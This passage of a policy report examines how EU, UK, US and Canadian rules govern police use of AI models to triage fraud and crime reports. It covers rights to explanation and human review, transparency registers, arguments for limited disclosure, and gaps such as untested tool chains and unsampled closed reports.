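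Public bodies must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, describing who it will affect, what could go wrong and how people can complain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets them reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment. It also weakened the general duty to train staff about AI, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

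Providers and public deployers must register high-risk systems in an EU database. Systems under the law-enforcement entries go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. This restriction does not cover the emergency-call entry, so the public could probably look up a police system that ranks emergency calls but not one that predicts which fraud victims will pay again.

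Providers that rely on the exception must also register. In 2026, the European Union shortened the registration entry by removing the summary of why the provider thinks the system is not high-risk. The provider must still write the full assessment, and national authorities can ask to see it.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bookkeeper could learn that a model had labelled her report "not at risk" and that a reviewer had accepted the label, but Article 86 would not guarantee her a faithful account of why the model chose it. She would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86 if the centre had used only a model that ranks reports by the chance of solving them, because that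 model is unlikely to be high-risk.

### When the EU rules apply

Police do not yet have to follow the high-risk rules. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, was ready and the rest were still in development.

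A high-risk system already in use before December 2027 falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that started using a model in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before the deadline. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change. It is less clear whether a new prompt or codebook would, even though either can change thousands of labels.

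### Decisions that software makes alone

The Law Enforcement Directive, an EU data protection law from 2016, already applies through each member state's legislation. Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. National law can authorise such decisions, but it must at least give the person a right to human intervention. The rule covers victims as well as suspects and applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

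Article 11 does not mention closing a crime report, so a court would have to decide whether doing so significantly affects the victim. There is a good argument that it does when money is still leaving the account or the victim is in danger. The argument is weaker for a £40 loss with no leads, because an officer would have closed the report anyway.

A court would also have to decide whether software had made the decision alone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. That case concerned the EU's general data protection law, which has a similar rule. A court might treat a triage label the same way if reviewers almost always accept it.

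It is much less clear that Article 11 helps a victim whose report stays open at the bottom of a queue that staff never finish. She could argue that the ranking itself is the decision, but the police would answer that nobody has decided anything yet.

### The United Kingdom

UK police used to need legal authority for any significant decision that software made alone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with effect from February 2026. Police may now let software make such decisions if they tell the person affected about the decision and let that person comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. They can withhold these safeguards where necessary, for example to protect an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

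The old restriction still applies to sensitive data, which includes information about health. A decision that relies on such data without meaningful human involvement needs legal authority or the explicit consent of the person the data describes. The bookkeeper's remark that she no longer saw much point in anything could count as health information, particularly if the model uses it to judge her mental state. A centre that closed her report automatically after that assessment would have a weak legal justification.

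Under the new law, a decision is automated if there is no *meaningful* human involvement. The reviewer who closed the bookkeeper's 900-word report after 21 seconds had probably not read it, so the centre might struggle to show meaningful involvement. Records of review times would then matter legally as well as for quality control.

Before they start, the police must also carry out a data protection impact assessment if the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and they must consider the effects on groups that equality law protects. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken the equality duty by not doing enough to check whether the software was biased. A fraud centre could likewise test whether its model misses urgent reports more often when they come from older victims, disabled victims or people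 who write in imperfect English.

Police chiefs adopted a *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing* in 2023. It commits forces to principles such as transparency, explainability and accountability, but a victim cannot enforce it. The government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for publishing what a tool does, how people oversee it and what its risks are. Government policy requires central departments to use the template, but police forces can choose whether to, so the City of London Police could run a triage model without publishing a record.

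In January 2026 the government announced a national centre for AI in policing, called Police.AI, with £115 million over three years. It also promised a public register of the AI that police forces use and how they have checked it. The register would fill much of the gap left by the voluntary standard, especially if entries included recall and the results of checks on unflagged reports, but it would add little if it only listed product names.

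The November 2025 workshop on language models in policing was meant to supply more detailed guidance, which Ogbonna and colleagues describe as practical guidance to help forces test a system rigorously before they decide to adopt it. Over a day and a half, people from police forces, government, universities and companies discussed how forces should evaluate these models, then tested real systems in a hackathon. The workshop called for checks on whether officers really make the final decision. Such checks would suit a fraud centre well, but guidance alone would not bind a force.

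### The United States

The main federal rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its impact. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to make existing systems comply.

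Suppose the FBI used a model to sort complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. If staff never opened complaints that the model did not flag, the model would be a principal basis for ignoring them, and the FBI should treat it as high-impact. If the model only suggested a fraud type and staff read every complaint, the FBI could reasonably decide that the model was not high-impact. Each agency decides which of its own systems are high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive some of the requirements with a written justification.

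Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. Outsiders can see from these that a tool exists, but an entry of a few lines seldom shows how often the tool misses urgent cases.

The memorandum does not bind state or local police, who handle most American crime. They have to look to state law instead. California's SB 524, for example, covers AI-written police reports but probably not triage labels. Victims also have little basis for a court challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973) that a private citizen has no legally recognised interest in whether the state prosecutes someone else.

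### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using such a system, an institution must complete an *algorithmic impact assessment* and publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system in one of four impact levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements, and at the top two, a person must make the final decision. Institutions must also tell people how to challenge a decision.

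The RCMP is a federal body, but its triage may not count as an administrative decision. The directive defines an administrative decision as one an official makes under legal powers that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Refusing someone a benefit clearly fits this definition. Choosing which frauds to investigate is closer to ordinary police discretion, and a victim has no general right to an investigation.

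On the other hand, a victim has an obvious interest in whether anyone reads her report, and the directive covers software that only assists a decision. The RCMP could avoid the argument by completing and publishing an assessment anyway. This would be especially worthwhile for the tools being considered for identifying fraud victims at risk of self-harm. The directive does not cover provincial and city police forces.

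### What a victim can challenge

| Rule | Binding on police? | Who checks | What the public can see | What a victim can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Data protection or similar authority | Little for law-enforcement systems | An explanation; an investigation by the authority |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive | Yes, through national law | Data protection authority and courts | Little | Human intervention if software decided alone |
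| UK data protection law | Yes | Data protection regulator and courts | Voluntary records; promised register | Human intervention, and a chance to contest the decision, if software decided alone |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies only | The agency and the White House budget office | Yearly inventory | Any appeal the agency offers |
| Canadian directive | Federal bodies, if the decision is administrative | The institution and the Treasury Board | Published impact assessment | Any recourse the institution offers |

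Most of these rights help only victims who know a model was involved. The bookkeeper might suspect this from a form letter, but she could not tell whether software or a person had closed her report.

In the UK, people who report a crime can ask the police for the personal data held about them, which should include the labels on their reports. The police normally have a month to answer and can withhold material if releasing it would harm an investigation. People can also complain to the force and ask for a review if they are unhappy with the outcome. A court can examine whether the decision was lawful, but judicial review is expensive and people normally have to apply within three months.

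The Victims' Right to Review scheme lets victims challenge decisions not to prosecute. It covers cases in which police have identified and interviewed a suspect, so it would not help a victim whose report fails triage, which comes before those steps.

The quickest remedy may be to send Report Fraud more information, which can trigger a new assessment. The bookkeeper could supply the account number she left out of the box, but only if she knows it was missing, so the closing letter should tell her. A sentence such as "We found no bank account or phone number for the suspect" would help her more than a general description of the algorithm, if it was the real reason.

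The Canadian Victims Bill of Rights gives victims the right to ask about the status and outcome of an investigation. It also lets them complain to the federal body involved, but not sue over a breach.

### The case for limited disclosure

Police have a reasonable argument for keeping some details private. If offenders learned that a centre rarely examined losses below £5,000, they could take £4,900 from each victim. If they knew which phrases raised a report's rank, they could coach victims to avoid them or flood the centre with false reports containing them. The non-public section of the EU's register and the exemptions in freedom of information laws reflect this concern.

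Critics reply that the police can protect such details without hiding the whole system. In 2022 the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee recommended making the UK transparency standard mandatory and extending it to the algorithms that police use. A public entry could give a model's purpose, supplier, test results and rules for human review while leaving out its exact threshold. If a model finds 90% of urgent reports, publishing that figure would help offenders very little, and victims' groups could use it to ask what happens to the other 10%.

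The critics have the better argument about basic facts. The Home Office published the old system's £100,000 loss rule in the 2018 study by Scholes, so officials have been willing to reveal even a threshold. Where secrecy is justified, an independent body should be able to see the full system and publish its conclusions. The EU's arrangement allows for this access, but it does not require an authority to publish its findings about a particular police model.

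### Risks that the rules leave open

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) is useful for checking how complete these rules are. It identifies 15 police tasks that language models could take on in England and Wales, such as summarising intelligence and drafting witness statements. It also describes 17 risks, with 42 examples of how these could make a case wrongly continue or stop. In a Hertfordshire police trial, for instance, software added a woman's height and hair colour to a witness statement, although nobody had described her in the interview.

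Existing rules at least partly address some of the 17 risks, but several others have no adequate rule. Data protection law covers leaks of personal information, and the AI Act's logging and security duties address missing records and prompt attacks in high-risk systems.

Calder and colleagues found no consensus on how to test language models used by police or who should set the tests. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum recall for finding victims in danger.

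Measures of classification such as precision and recall depend on people agreeing about the right label, and the readers of the Boston police notes sometimes disagreed. Calder and colleagues are therefore too optimistic about classification when they say that it has these established measures, whereas a summary often has no correct version to compare it with.

When several tools process the same report in turn, their errors can add up even if each tool passes its own test. A victim might translate her account with one program, a reporting centre might summarise it with another, and a local force might rank the summary with a third. If each step independently preserved 95% of the signs of danger, only about 86% would remain after all three. The Commission's draft treats connected components as one system when deciding whether they are high-risk, but no rule requires separate organisations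 to test the whole chain.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documents for ten years, but not to keep the model itself in working order. If a supplier disappears, an auditor might have a full description of the model and no way to rerun it. A police force can protect itself against this in the contract, but only if it raises the issue before buying.

The rules work best when a force formally adopts a system for a stated purpose. Calder and colleagues report that West Midlands Police used inaccurate intelligence when deciding to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a football match in 2025. The chief constable later wrote that an error about a match against West Ham had come from Microsoft Copilot, a general AI assistant, and not from a Google search as the force had believed. An officer who pastes a victim's narrative into a similar tool and asks whether the case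 is worth investigating is using AI for triage, but no register would list that use.

Sorting victims' reports is not among the 15 tasks, and the catalogue mostly covers cases that police have already begun to work on. Calder and colleagues make one argument that applies to triage. They suggest that if software searches more video than anyone could have watched, missing some frames may matter little because the alternative was to find none. A centre with thousands of unread reports could make the same argument for a model that finds 180 of 200 urgent ones.

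That argument fails once the centre closes the reports that the model did not flag. None of these rules specifically requires a centre to read a random sample of those reports, so the centre could comply with every rule and never learn that it had missed 20 victims.
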